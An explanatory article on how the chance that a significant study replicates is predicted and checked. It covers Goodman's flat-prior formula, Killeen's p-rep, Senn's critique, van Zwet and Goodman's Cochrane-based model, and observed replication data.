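# Checking predicted replication frequencies against the Open Science Collaboration, Many Labs and Cochrane data

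## What a replication frequency is and how one is predicted

A replication repeats the method of an earlier study, the original, on new participants to check whether its finding holds up. The replication frequency, or observed replication rate, is the share of replications that succeed by a stated criterion. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) covers hundreds of replication attempts in those fields, and about half of the well-powered ones found a statistically significant effect in the same direction as the original.

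Whether a replication frequency of one half is bad depends on what sound research would have produced, and several statisticians have worked out formulas to predict that. Each formula uses the original study's result to calculate a replication probability, the chance that a repeat will also reach significance. If the formula gives 0.30 for a large group of studies, about 30 percent of them should replicate. A formula is calibrated if its predictions match the observed frequencies in this way across their whole range. Vu and Faridani (2026) point out in *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* that a forecaster who assigns 0.30 to every study is perfectly calibrated if 30 percent replicate, but cannot tell which ones will.

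### One trial in numbers

This section uses an invented trial from *Understanding statistics for biomedical research through the lens of replication* (Llewelyn, 2025). Each of 100 patients takes both a blood-pressure treatment and a control, and the investigators record the difference between the two readings. Blood pressure is on average 1.96 mmHg lower on treatment, and the differences have a standard deviation of 10 mmHg.

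An average over 100 patients varies much less than a single patient's reading. Its standard error is the typical distance, due to sampling alone, between the estimate and the true effect, which is the average difference the trial would approach if it kept recruiting similar patients forever. The standard error equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of observations, here 10/√100 = 1 mmHg. Dividing the estimate by its standard error gives the z-value, 1.96. Because the z-value has no units, we can use it to compare a blood-pressure trial with, say, a memory experiment.

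The P value is the chance of getting an estimate at least this far from zero, in either direction, if the treatment had no effect. For a z-value of 1.96 it is 0.05, the conventional limit for calling a result statistically significant. Llewelyn often uses the one-sided P value, which counts estimates in one direction only and is half as large, 0.025. The 95 percent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate, so from 0 to 3.92 mmHg. Intervals built this way contain the true effect in 95 percent of studies. This trial's interval just touches zero, which is equivalent to a P value of exactly 0.05.

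The signal-to-noise ratio is the true effect divided by the standard error, and the z-value is that ratio plus random noise. If the treatment really lowers pressure by 1 mmHg, the signal-to-noise ratio is 1, and the other 0.96 of the z-value came from chance in which patients were drawn. Nobody can tell from the trial alone how much of the z-value is signal and how much is noise.

### When a replication counts as a success

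Most predictions in this literature concern the significance criterion, which counts a replication as successful if its two-sided P value is 0.05 or lower and its effect has the same sign as the original. The criterion is simple and works for almost any kind of study, but its sharp cutoff at 0.05 is an obvious defect.

Suppose a second blood-pressure trial, again with 100 patients, finds a difference of 1.5 mmHg with a P value of 0.13. The replication fails by the significance criterion but succeeds by three others. Its estimate has the same sign as the original, which is a criterion some authors prefer. The original estimate of 1.96 mmHg lies inside the second trial's confidence interval (−0.46 to 3.46), which is another common criterion. Pooling the two trials also gives a significant result, with a combined estimate of 1.73 mmHg and a P value of about 0.014.

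The criteria can also disagree in the opposite direction. A second trial with 900 patients that found 0.8 mmHg would have a standard error of 0.33 and a P value of 0.016. It would meet the significance criterion, but the upper limit of its interval would be 1.45, below the original estimate.

A small, imprecise replication can easily satisfy the interval criterion, even if its estimate is near zero. The combined estimate includes the original result, so any exaggeration in the original carries over into the verdict. Some projects also ask the replicating team to judge, yes or no, whether the result replicated.

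The measured replication rate depends a good deal on the criterion for success. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* reports replications of 274 claims from 164 papers, with the outcomes scored in thirteen ways. The success rates ranged from 28.6 to 74.8 percent. By the significance criterion, 49.3 percent of papers replicated, which was also the median rate. A prediction made for one criterion is therefore a poor guide to the rate under another.

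### Three kinds of data

The predictions in this literature face three bodies of data, and only two of them contain replications that somebody set out to do.

*Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (Open Science Collaboration, 2015) paired each of 100 studies from the 2008 issues of three psychology journals with a single new replication. The teams used the original materials where they could get them and sent their protocols to the original authors for review. Because each pair yields only one yes-or-no result, the data give a replication rate for the whole collection (36 percent by the significance criterion) but don't show how often any one study would replicate.

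The Many Labs projects repeated each of a few effects at many sites. Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating variation in replicability*, ran 13 effects in 36 samples with 6,344 participants, using the same computer-administered procedure everywhere. The larger *Many Labs 2* covered 28 findings, each in about half of 125 samples, with 15,305 participants from 36 countries and territories. This design can detect heterogeneity, meaning real variation in the true effect between places or populations, which a single replication cannot separate from chance. However, Klein and colleagues chose short, simple studies that would run in a web browser, and they already knew some of them to be highly replicable, so their success rate is not an estimate of the replication rate in psychology as a whole.

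The Cochrane Database of Systematic Reviews collects medical trials, most of them randomised, and groups them by the question they address. *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage* (van Zwet, Schwab and Senn, 2020) uses one estimate and its standard error from each of 23,747 randomised Cochrane trials. *How large should the next study be?* (van Zwet and Goodman, 2022) uses 45,955 z-values from the same database. Neither paper pairs a trial with a later repeat of it. The replication frequencies that other authors quote "from Cochrane" are therefore calculated from a statistical model fitted to single trials, rather than counted from observed replications.

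### Four meanings of power

Power is the chance that a study will give a significant result. It depends on the size of the true effect, which is unknown, so the calculated power varies with what we substitute for it. For the blood-pressure trial, this gives at least four different values for power, all with the same standard error of 1 mmHg.

| Quantity | Effect that it takes as true | Value for the blood-pressure trial |
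|---|---|---|
| Planned power | The effect the designers assumed | 80%, if they assumed 2.8 mmHg |
| Actual power | The real effect | 17%, if the real effect is 1 mmHg |
| Post hoc power | The estimate just obtained, 1.96 mmHg | 50% |
| Replication probability | All possible effects, weighted by how plausible the original result makes them | 50% or about 29%, depending on the model |

The figure of 2.8 for planned power is the sum of 1.96 and 0.84. An estimate must exceed 1.96 standard errors to be significant, and the true effect must lie another 0.84 standard errors above that threshold for this to happen 80 percent of the time. Designers of clinical trials usually aim for 80 or 90 percent power.

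Actual power tends to be far lower, and van Zwet and Goodman put its median in the Cochrane trials at 15 percent. This is partly because treatments seldom work as well as their developers hope. Researchers with limited money or patients also tend to assume a large effect because it justifies a small trial. Van Zwet and colleagues stress that low actual power does not by itself mean the sample-size calculation was wrong. The calculation ensures a good chance of detecting an effect that would matter to patients, if that effect exists.

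Post hoc power is the measure to avoid, because it treats the estimate as if it were the true effect and contains no information beyond the P value. It is easy to confuse with the replication probability, since both can equal 0.50 when the original P value is exactly 0.05. At other P values they differ. At a P value of 0.01, for example, post hoc power is 0.73, while the most common formula for the replication probability gives 0.67. They differ because post hoc power ignores uncertainty about the true effect.

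### Why a second result is harder to predict than the truth

Someone who knows only the result of the blood-pressure trial can forecast whether the true effect is above zero and whether a second trial with 100 patients will give an estimate above zero. The second forecast is less certain. Llewelyn explains why by splitting that forecast into two stages.

An estimate of 1.96 mmHg could come from a true effect of 1 or of 3. To assign probabilities to the possible true effects, the forecaster needs a prior distribution, meaning how plausible each one was before the trial. The simplest is a flat prior, which treats every size of effect as equally likely. With a flat prior, the possible true effects form a bell curve centred on 1.96 with a standard deviation of 1, and 97.5 percent of that curve lies above zero.

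The second trial recruits new patients, so its estimate will also miss the true effect by some amount. This sampling error is independent of the error in the first estimate, so their variances (the squares of the standard deviations) add: 1 + 1 = 2. The forecast for the second estimate is again a bell curve centred on 1.96, now with a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The chance that this estimate falls above zero is 0.917, and it would reach 0.975 only if the second trial were infinitely large and so had no sampling error.

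By the same arithmetic, a 95 percent confidence interval contains the estimates of about 83 percent of repeat studies of equal size, not 95 percent as readers often assume. To hold 95 percent of them, the range would have to stretch from −0.81 to 4.73 mmHg.

The calculations so far assume a flat prior, which spreads its weight evenly over all effect sizes. This is a strong assumption because most of that weight falls on enormous effects, which implies that the signal-to-noise ratio is probably very large. Van Zwet and Goodman instead used the distribution of signal-to-noise ratios that they estimated from the Cochrane trials, where large values are rare. For a P value of 0.05, this lowers the chance that the original sign is correct from 0.98 to 0.93, and the chance that a replication of the same size agrees on the sign from 0.92 to 0.83.

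Some such assumption is necessary because, as Vu and Faridani note, the replication probability for any P value could in principle lie anywhere from 0.025 to nearly 1. If the blood-pressure treatment has no effect, a second trial will be significant in the original direction 2.5 percent of the time. If the true effect is 5 mmHg, the second trial will almost always be significant in that direction.

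To meet the significance criterion, the second trial needs an estimate of at least 1.96 mmHg, because its standard error is 1 mmHg. With a flat prior, the forecast is centred on that value, so half of the curve lies above it and the replication probability is 0.50. This result follows from calculations that Steven Goodman published in 1992. It surprises most people when they first see it, because they expect a significant result to replicate more than half the time.

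Later models give lower numbers, for conflicting reasons. Van Zwet and Goodman use the Cochrane distribution and get 0.29. Llewelyn keeps the flat prior and gets 0.283, because he divides the second trial's estimate by the combined standard error of both studies, 1.41, which raises the threshold for significance from 1.96 to 2.77 mmHg. Vu and Faridani allow for significant results being more likely to be published, and estimate 0.10 to 0.25 for three experimental literatures in economics, psychology and social science. All of these figures are for replications of the same size as the original. Real replications often have more participants, which raises the observed rate. The models differ on whether the chance of a second significant result after an original P value of 0.05 is one half or nearer three in ten.

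## Goodman's prediction from the original result alone

In a 1992 paper in *Statistics in Medicine*, Steven Goodman calculated how likely a second experiment of the same size is to reach significance, given the P value of the first. He considered original P values between 0.10 and 0.001 and assumed a flat prior, so the calculation needs only the original result. He used the low probabilities he found, such as 0.50 for a P value of 0.05, to argue that P values overstate the evidence against the hypothesis of no effect. Van Zwet and Goodman note that trial statisticians had proposed a similar calculation in 1986 under the name predictive power.

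### From one z-value to the next

The derivation is easiest in z-values. Call the original study's z-value z. With a flat prior, as in the blood-pressure example, the forecast for the z-value of a same-sized replication is a bell curve centred on z with a variance of 2, of which 1 comes from uncertainty about the signal-to-noise ratio and 1 from the replication's own noise. To meet the significance criterion the replication's z-value must exceed 1.96, and the centre of the curve lies (z − 1.96)/√2 standard deviations above that threshold. This gives the flat-prior formula:

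replication probability = Φ((z − 1.96)/√2)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. For an original P value of 0.05, z is 1.96 and the formula gives Φ(0) = 0.50. For a P value of 0.01, z is 2.58, the centre of the predicted distribution lies 0.44 standard deviations above the threshold, and the probability is 0.67. The probability is 0.73 for a P value of 0.005 and 0.83 for 0.001, so about one in six repeats should miss significance even when the original result is one most readers would consider very strong.

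Averaging the actual power over the true effects that remain possible after the original result gives the same numbers. They are lower than post hoc power when z is above 1.96 because power rises less for a larger true effect than it falls for a smaller one. For a P value of 0.01, the power is 0.73 if the true signal-to-noise ratio equals the estimate, 2.58. The power drops to 0.35 if the true ratio is one unit lower, but rises only to 0.95 if it is one unit higher, because power cannot exceed 1. These two cases are equally likely under a flat prior, so the average falls below 0.73.

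The 0.50 figure applies to a P value of exactly 0.05. Someone who knows only that a study was "significant at the 5 percent level" should expect a higher chance of replication, since most significant P values are below 0.05. Stephen Senn (2002), in *A comment on replication, p-values and evidence*, compares this to measuring blood pressure twice. Men whose first diastolic reading was above 100 mmHg will have a higher average second reading than men whose first reading was exactly 100.

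The formula also treats the standard error as known, which is a poor approximation for the small experiments common in psychology. *Killeen's Probability of Replication and Predictive Probabilities* (Lecoutre, Lecoutre and Poitevineau, 2010) gives the exact version for t-tests. With 10 degrees of freedom (11 participants, each serving as their own control), the predicted probability of replication is 0.71 instead of 0.67 for an original P value of 0.01, and 0.90 instead of 0.83 for 0.001. For a P value of 0.05, it is 0.50 at any sample size.

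### Larger replications

If the replication is c times as large as the original, its standard error shrinks by a factor of √c, and its signal-to-noise ratio grows by the same factor. The uncertainty about that ratio grows too, so its variance becomes c. Adding the replication's own noise gives a total variance of 1 + c, and the formula becomes:

replication probability = Φ((z√c − 1.96)/√(1 + c))

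Suppose the second blood-pressure trial has 200 patients instead of 100. Then c = 2, z√c is 2.77, and the probability is Φ(0.81/1.73) = 0.68. The probability would be 0.81 with 400 patients, 0.90 with 1,000 and 0.32 with 50.

As c grows without limit, the formula approaches Φ(z), which is 0.975 for the blood-pressure trial. A large enough trial would find any nonzero effect significant, so it would fail to replicate the original only if the true effect had the opposite sign. The limit is therefore the chance that the original estimate has the right sign, which equals 1 minus half the two-sided P value.

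| Original P value | Significant again, same size | Significant again, twice the size | Significant again, unlimited size | Same sign, same size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.950 | 0.878 |
| 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.975 | 0.917 |
| 0.01 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.995 | 0.966 |
| 0.005 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.998 | 0.976 |
| 0.001 | 0.83 | 0.94 | over 0.999 | 0.990 |

All these figures assume that both studies measure the same true effect. Lecoutre and colleagues call such repeats exact replications and distinguish them from the broad replications that researchers run in practice, which involve small changes in method or population. Predicting a broad replication requires some knowledge of how much those changes matter, which a flat prior does not provide.

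### Killeen's same-sign probability

The last column of the table shows the probability of replication, or p-rep, which Peter Killeen proposed in *Psychological Science* in 2005 as a replacement for the P value. He counted a replication as successful as long as its effect had the same sign as the original. With a flat prior, this probability is Φ(z/√2), which is 0.917 for the blood-pressure trial.

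Killeen's figure and Goodman's come from the same forecast but use different thresholds for success. For the blood-pressure trial, Goodman's threshold is at the centre of the bell curve, while Killeen's is at zero, 1.39 standard deviations below the centre. Killeen's criterion is also much easier to meet by chance, because if a treatment does nothing, a second trial will still match the sign of the first half the time, but it will meet Goodman's criterion only 2.5 percent of the time. A same-sign probability of 0.5 is therefore the lowest possible value and provides no information.

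This makes the scale easy to misread. *prep Misestimates the Probability of Replication* (Iverson, Lee and Wagenmakers) quotes Killeen as suggesting that an assistant professor might choose lines of research where p-rep is typically above 0.8, and a tenured risk taker ones where it is around 0.6. For a single result, those values correspond to two-sided P values of about 0.23 and 0.72.

The journal's editor encouraged authors to report p-rep from 2006 to 2009. Lecoutre and colleagues checked two monthly issues from that period and found p-rep in 20 of 27 articles. In 10 of those 20 the values were too low, in most cases apparently because the authors had put a two-sided P value into a formula that needs a one-sided value. Interest declined after statistical criticism and a change of editor, according to Replication Index's *P-REP (2005-2009)* (2017).

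Lecoutre and colleagues also report a 1993 experiment in which 50 psychology researchers read about a difference with a P value of 0.05. The researchers estimated the chance that a repeat would find a difference of the same sign, and the chance that it would also be significant. The correct answers under a flat prior were 0.92 and about 0.50. Half gave nearly equal estimates for the two, and about a third gave identical ones.

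### Senn's defence of a modest figure

In a 2002 letter replying to Goodman, Senn accepted the calculations, apart from slight numerical details. He thought them useful as a warning that a repeat of a marginally significant study may well miss significance, and as a reason not to overreact when trials of the same treatment disagree. But he denied that a replication probability of 0.50 counts against P values.

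One of his reasons is that the replication probability depends on the size of a future study. The same blood-pressure result has a replication probability of 0.32, 0.50 or 0.81 depending on whether the next team recruits 50, 100 or 400 patients. The first trial's evidence about the treatment cannot depend on that choice.

His more interesting argument is that a high replication probability would be absurd. Suppose that a P value of 0.05 made it nearly certain that a second trial would also reach 0.05. Two blood-pressure trials that each find 1.96 mmHg have a pooled P value of 0.0056, so after the first trial one could be nearly certain that the pooled P value after the second would be at least that small. An anticipated trial would then provide almost as much evidence as a completed one. The philosopher Deborah Mayo recalls Senn's comparison with a defence lawyer who has one alibi witness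 and claims to have two because another could have been found. Her December 2025 post on the Error Statistics blog, *Modest replication probabilities of p-values*, also reprints excerpts from the letter.

Under probability theory, someone who is 97.5 percent sure that the treatment works must expect to be 97.5 percent sure on average after the second trial. With a flat prior, the second trial has an even chance of lowering the pooled P value to 0.0056 or less, and about a 21 percent chance of leaving the pooled evidence weaker than the first trial's alone. The setbacks are less frequent than the gains but larger, so the average stays at 97.5 percent.

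Senn adds that a replication rate of one half, if it persisted over a long series of trials, would be convincing evidence that a treatment works, because a useless treatment would produce a significant benefit in only one trial out of forty. In the comments on Mayo's post, Llewelyn agrees that modest replication probabilities are no cause for concern, although his own formula gives a probability of 0.283.

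Senn explained why no sensible formula will give a probability near 1 for a borderline result. His argument does not support 0.50 in particular, because the requirement that beliefs stay the same on average holds for any prior distribution. He thought the flat prior "rarely appropriate".

### What the flat prior assumes

The formula's weakness is that its flat prior gives too much weight to enormous effects. Iverson and colleagues point out that it treats standardised effects of 500, 50, 5 and 0.5 as equally likely, although an effect of 1 is already a full standard deviation. A flat prior on the signal-to-noise ratio, even if we cut it off at plus and minus 100, puts 95 percent of its weight beyond plus or minus 5, where a study has more than 99 percent power. Someone who believed this before the blood-pressure trial would have to regard a z-value of 1.96 as surprisingly small.

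The formula therefore makes no allowance for exaggeration. The best guess for the true effect under the formula is always the estimate itself, even when the estimate drew attention only because it was large enough to be significant. A prior that favours small effects moves the best guess closer to zero and lowers the replication probability.

How far the replication probability falls below Goodman's figure depends on how widely the true effects are spread. If the signal-to-noise ratios of comparable studies form a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation τ, an original z-value shrinks by the factor τ²/(1 + τ²). For a P value of 0.05, the replication probability is 0.21 if τ is 1, 0.39 if τ is 2 and 0.48 if τ is 5. It approaches Goodman's 0.50 only as τ grows without limit, so his figure is the most optimistic one possible within this family of priors.

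Iverson and colleagues simulated the effect on Killeen's measure, p-rep, which has the same prior. In one simulated experiment with ten people per group, the true effect was 0.28 standard deviations, but the estimate was 0.90 by chance. p-rep was 0.90, while the actual probability of a matching sign was 0.73. Over a million experiments with mostly small true effects, the root mean square error of p-rep was 0.22. For large effects, p-rep was too low. With a true effect of 1 and the same group size, it averaged about 0.90, while the actual probability was about 0.95.

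In *The general problem I have with noninformatively-derived Bayesian probabilities* (2015), the statistician Andrew Gelman discusses a study that compared the sex ratios of the children of attractive and less attractive parents. A reasonable reanalysis gave a P value of about 0.2. With a flat prior, that means a 90 percent probability that the true difference has the observed sign, a figure Gelman does not believe. The flat-prior formula would also give a repeat of the same size a 32 percent chance of a significant result.

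Killeen and his colleague Federico Sanabria defended the flat prior on the grounds that it adds no information from outside the experiment. Lecoutre and colleagues similarly argue that such priors suit scientific reporting, where readers want to know what this one study contributes before anyone's opinions are added. With a flat prior, every reader who starts from the same P value gets the same answer. The convention has lasted, and in *Replication*, Gandevia, Cumming and colleagues (2021) still put the chance that an exact replication of a result near 0.05 reaches significance at about 50 percent.

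Iverson and colleagues reply that the scale of measurement is part of the experiment. If someone reports a response time without saying whether it is in seconds or tenths of a second, the listener doesn't know what number to expect, so a flat prior is fair. A standardised effect has no such ambiguity. Anyone in the field knows that 0.3 is more likely than 3 and that 30 will not happen.

The flat prior does little harm in a very precise study, because τ is then large and the answer is close to 0.50 anyway. The accuracy of the formula therefore depends on how large the true effects in a field are compared with the standard errors of its studies, which can't be estimated from a single result. The flat-prior figure is a usable convention for summarizing one study, but it can forecast how many studies in a large collection will replicate only if high actual power is the norm. The median actual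 power in the Cochrane trials is 15 percent.

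## Predicting from the spread of true effects in Cochrane trials

Van Zwet and Goodman replaced the flat prior with a distribution based on 45,955 z-values from Cochrane trials, one for the main efficacy outcome of each study. With that many trials, it is possible to estimate how large true effects usually are compared with standard errors, which a single trial cannot show.

### Removing the noise from the z-values

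Van Zwet and Goodman point out that a trial's signal-to-noise ratio depends on its design as well as its treatment. Investigators try to recruit enough patients to detect the effect they hope for, but no more, because extra patients cost money and bear an unnecessary burden. If the hoped-for effect is real, the signal-to-noise ratio is 2.8 for a trial with 80 percent planned power and 3.2 for one with 90 percent, whatever the disease. This convention keeps the ratios of very different trials within a common range, which helps justify pooling a cancer trial with a trial of a cold remedy.

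We can't observe the ratios directly, but the noise in each z-value has a standard deviation of 1, so the variance of the z-values is the variance of the ratios plus 1. If no treatment had any effect, the z-values would form a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The actual histogram is much wider because of the true effects.

A single normal curve fits the histogram badly because too many trials have very large z-values. Van Zwet and Goodman therefore fitted a mixture, a weighted sum of normal curves with different widths. They tried one to six curves and found that using more than four made little difference. Adding noise to a normal curve gives another normal curve with a variance larger by 1, so they could remove the noise by subtracting 1 from the variance of each of the four curves, a step called deconvolution.

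The subtraction is correct only if the noise is normal with a standard deviation of 1, which requires unbiased estimates and accurate standard errors. Van Zwet and colleagues consider this appropriate for trials with about 60 participants or more. The median Cochrane trial has 91 participants, but a quarter have 44 or fewer, so the approximation is rough for a good part of the database. The subtraction also removes only random noise, so if poor blinding inflates a trial's estimate, the inflation is counted as signal.

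Each signal-to-noise ratio corresponds to one value of actual power, so the distribution of ratios also gives the distribution of power. Only 12 percent of the trials reach 80 percent power. Mean power is 29 percent, above the median of 15 percent, because the distribution is U-shaped, with many trials near the minimum and a smaller group near 100 percent.

Mean power is the average chance of a significant result, so it should equal the share of results that are significant. Mean power is 29 percent, and a direct count puts the share at 30 percent. The agreement confirms that the four curves fit the original z-values, but it is not evidence about repeats, because the comparison used none.

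### From a P value to a replication probability

If we knew a trial's signal-to-noise ratio, the replication probability would be its actual power. But we know only the P value, so the forecast is the average actual power of all trials with that P value. Van Zwet and Goodman calculate this average from the fitted mixture.

The arithmetic is easiest to follow with the mixture in *A New Look at P Values for Randomized Clinical Trials* (van Zwet, Gelman and colleagues, *NEJM Evidence*, 2023), a later analysis of 23,551 randomised Cochrane trials. The mixture has four curves, all centred on zero. One has a standard deviation of 1.74 for the z-values, so its variance is 3.03. Subtracting 1 leaves 2.03, and the square root of that, 1.42, is the standard deviation of the signal-to-noise ratios.

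| Fitted curve | Share of all trials | Standard deviation of z-values | Standard deviation of signal-to-noise ratios | Share of trials with P = 0.05 | Replication probability at P = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowest | 32% | 1.17 | 0.61 | 26% | 0.10 |
| Fairly narrow | 31% | 1.74 | 1.42 | 36% | 0.31 |
| Fairly wide | 30% | 2.38 | 2.16 | 34% | 0.40 |
| Widest | 7% | 5.73 | 5.64 | 4% | 0.48 |

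The last two columns follow from the first four. A z-value of 1.96 is unusual for the narrowest curve, whose z-values mostly lie closer to zero, so that curve's share drops from 32 to 26 percent once the P value is known. Within each curve, the original z-value shrinks by the factor τ²/(1 + τ²), where τ is the standard deviation of the ratios. If s stands for that factor, the replication probability within the curve is

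Φ((s·z − 1.96)/√(1 + s))

This becomes the flat-prior formula when s is 1. The narrowest curve has an s of 0.27 and a probability of 0.10. The widest has an s of 0.97 and a probability of 0.48, close to Goodman's figure. The average of the four probabilities, weighted by the shares in the fifth column, is 0.29.

The same weights give a best guess for the true effect. In the blood-pressure trial, this is 1.24 mmHg, compared with the observed 1.96 mmHg. The four curves are only a way to fit the histogram and don't represent medically distinct groups of trials.

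For other P values, van Zwet and Goodman report the following probabilities. The last three columns show how many times larger than the original a replication must be for a 50, 80 or 90 percent chance of meeting the significance criterion.

| Original P value | Flat prior | Cochrane distribution | Original sign correct (Cochrane) | Size for 50% | Size for 80% | Size for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
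| 0.10 | 0.41 | 0.23 | 0.90 | 3.9 | 41.7 | impossible |
| 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.93 | 2.6 | 16.3 | 133.7 |
| 0.03 | 0.56 | 0.34 | 0.95 | 2.0 | 10.2 | 45.0 |
| 0.01 | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.98 | 1.3 | 5.0 | 13.4 |
| 0.005 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.0 | 3.6 | 8.3 |
| 0.001 | 0.83 | 0.64 | over 0.99 | 0.6 | 1.9 | 3.8 |

Even when the original P value is 0.001, a repeat of the same size has about a one in three chance of missing significance. The replication probability does not pass 0.80 until the original z-value is almost 4, or a P value of about 0.0001.

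The sample sizes differ from the flat-prior figures even more than the probabilities do. For an 80 percent chance of a significant result, a repeat of the 100-patient blood-pressure trial needs about 375 patients under the flat prior and 1,630 under the Cochrane distribution. Under the Cochrane distribution, a 90 percent chance requires more than 13,000. The numbers are this large because about a quarter of the trials with P = 0.05 come from the narrowest curve, where ratios near 0.5 are typical, and a trial with a ratio of 0.5 must be about 31 times as large to have 80 percent power. As with the flat prior, the chance of a significant repeat cannot exceed the chance that the original sign is correct, which is 0.90 for a P value of 0.10.

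Van Zwet and Goodman conclude that a failed repeat does not necessarily mean the first result was a fluke, because the original estimate usually has the correct sign even when a repeat is likely to miss significance.

### The figure for all significant trials

The 0.29 applies to trials that only just reach significance. For all significant trials together, the *NEJM Evidence* analysis gives a replication probability of 0.60. An observed replication rate is comparable to the second kind of probability, not the first, because a collection of published findings contains P values of every size below 0.05.

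The 0.60 comes from a simulation that van Zwet, Schwab and colleagues (2024) describe step by step in their lecture *A New Look at P-values for RCTs*. The simulation draws a million signal-to-noise ratios from the fitted distribution. It adds random noise to each ratio to get the original trial's z-value, and fresh noise to the same ratio to get the replication's. Unlike the real database, the simulated one contains the true ratios, so anyone can sort the trials by original P value and count the successful replications.

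| Original P value | Share of trials | Median exaggeration | 95% interval contains true effect | Sign correct | Replication probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.5 | 33% | 1.67 | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.15 |
| 0.05 to 0.1 | 7% | 1.74 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.26 |
| 0.01 to 0.05 | 10% | 1.56 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.37 |
| 0.005 to 0.01 | 3% | 1.41 | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.48 |
| 0.001 to 0.005 | 4% | 1.35 | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.58 |
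| 0.001 or less | 11% | 1.16 | 0.89 | over 0.99 | 0.86 |
| All above 0.05 | 71% | 1.20 | 0.97 | 0.71 | 0.13 |
| All 0.05 or less | 29% | 1.29 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.60 |

Exaggeration here is the size of the estimate divided by the size of the true effect. For P values between 0.01 and 0.05, half of the estimates are at least 56 percent too large. Exaggeration is just as bad for P values somewhat above 0.05, which van Zwet and colleagues take as a sign that it does not depend on crossing the significance threshold.

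The predicted probability of successful replication is 0.60 for all significant trials, but about 0.44 when trials with a P value of 0.001 or less are excluded. These trials make up about two fifths of the significant trials and account for more than half of the predicted successes.

Of 1,000 trials in the simulation, about 290 are significant the first time, and about 174 of those are significant again in the same direction when repeated. Of the 710 that are not significant the first time, about 92 become significant in the direction of their original estimate, and about 20 in the opposite direction. The second round has about as many significant results as the first, but from a partly different set of trials. Low actual power alone can therefore produce a replication rate of 60 percent, without fraud, changes in the true effects or useless treatments.

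No treatment in the simulation has a true effect of exactly zero, because a smooth curve gives that value no weight. This matters little for the replication probability. Chen, Guan and colleagues (2025) note in *Empirical Bayes learning from selectively reported confidence intervals* that a cluster of effects at exactly zero and a very narrow curve around zero give nearly the same answers. The main exception is the probability that the sign is correct, which has no clear meaning when the true effect is zero.

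### What the model assumes about the second trial

Both Cochrane analyses model the replication as a random number with the same signal-to-noise ratio as the original, so 0.29 and 0.60 are model estimates, not counts of repeated trials. The database groups trials by question, which would partly allow such a count, but van Zwet and Goodman treated every study separately.

The model assumes an exact replication, but real replications recruit different patients in different hospitals. If a fifth of the variance in signal-to-noise ratios came from such local differences, and a replication drew that part afresh, the mixture above would give a replication probability of 0.26 instead of 0.29 after P = 0.05. A little heterogeneity therefore lowers the probability only slightly for a borderline trial. It would matter more for a very large replication, where heterogeneity rather than noise accounts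 for most of the uncertainty.

The estimates also apply only to trials that resemble those in the database. Van Zwet and colleagues call this condition exchangeability, meaning that before seeing the result, a reader has no reason to expect the trial to differ from a randomly chosen Cochrane trial. The database is not a random sample of all trials, since a trial enters it largely because someone took an interest in the treatment and wrote a review.

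The predicted replication probability depends on the choice of reference group. Van Zwet and Gelman (2020), in *A proposal for informative default priors scaled by the standard error*, selected 178 Cochrane trials that compared a treatment with placebo in phase 3, the large late-stage tests that usually precede approval. They fitted two curves to the signal-to-noise ratios, with standard deviations of 2.1 and 3.6, much wider than the spread in most of the database. With this distribution, the replication probability after P = 0.05 is 0.42, well above 0.29 and closer to the flat-prior figure. Whether a reader should use 0.42 or 0.29 for a new phase 3 trial depends on how well the 178 z-values represent such trials. The narrower group seems to suit both me-too drugs and novel ones only if their sponsors screen candidates equally well beforehand.

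Selective publication could push the estimates in the other direction. If non-significant trials are missing from the database, the fitted distribution is too wide and the replication probabilities are too high. Cochrane reviewers search for unpublished trials, and the database is reputed to have little bias of this kind. To check, Chen and colleagues kept only the 6,119 of the 23,551 z-values with an absolute value of at least 2.1, assuming that publication does not depend on the size of the result beyond that point. From these they inferred how many smaller z-values there should have been.

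Their intervals for how many times as likely significant results are to be published as non-significant ones include 1, which means no bias, but have upper limits between 2 and 3. If significant results were twice as likely to be published, their share among all trials, published or not, would be 17 percent instead of 29, and mean actual power would also be lower. The data are compatible with a mean actual power of 0.29 and also with a lower one.

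### What happened when trials were followed up

Three kinds of empirical evidence bear on these predictions, and they support different conclusions. The most direct comes from Cochrane itself. Nagendran, Pereira and colleagues (2016), in *Very large treatment effects in randomised trials as an empirical marker*, looked for small trials with very large effects that a large trial later tested. The first trial had to show a significant relative risk of 0.2 or less, or of 5 or more, and the later one had to include at least 200 patients who had the outcome and 200 who did not. Only 44 of 85,002 sets of pooled trials met these conditions.

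The effect was smaller in the later trials in 43 of the 44 cases. In 25 cases (57 percent) the later result was significant in the same direction. The close agreement with the 0.60 for all significant Cochrane trials is misleading, because the later trials were far larger than the first ones and should have been significant more often.

The shortfall is in the cases where the first trial had a P value of 0.001 or higher. The later trial succeeded in 6 of those 23 cases, or 26 percent, with a 95 percent interval from roughly 13 to 47 percent. When the first P value was below 0.001, the later trial succeeded in 19 of 21 cases, in line with the model's 0.86 for a replication of equal size. The first trials had a median of 14 patients with the outcome, so the later ones typically had at least fourteen times as many. By van Zwet and Goodman's multipliers, replications of that relative size should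 succeed about 80 percent of the time after P = 0.05, and about 90 percent after P = 0.01.

Chance cannot explain a gap of this size, but several features of the sample can. Nagendran and colleagues rated only 9 of the 44 first trials at low risk of bias. The normal approximation behind the z-values is poor with so few events, and the later trials were not exact replications. The cases were also selected for being extreme, so they show that the Cochrane probabilities are much too optimistic for a small trial with an enormous effect and a moderate P value, but they provide little evidence about an ordinary trial.

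Small early trials of COVID-19 treatments showed milder exaggeration. *The Impact of Study Size on COVID‐19 Treatment Outcomes* found that small trials published before the first large one had odds ratios about 19 percent more favourable to the treatment than those of the large trials.

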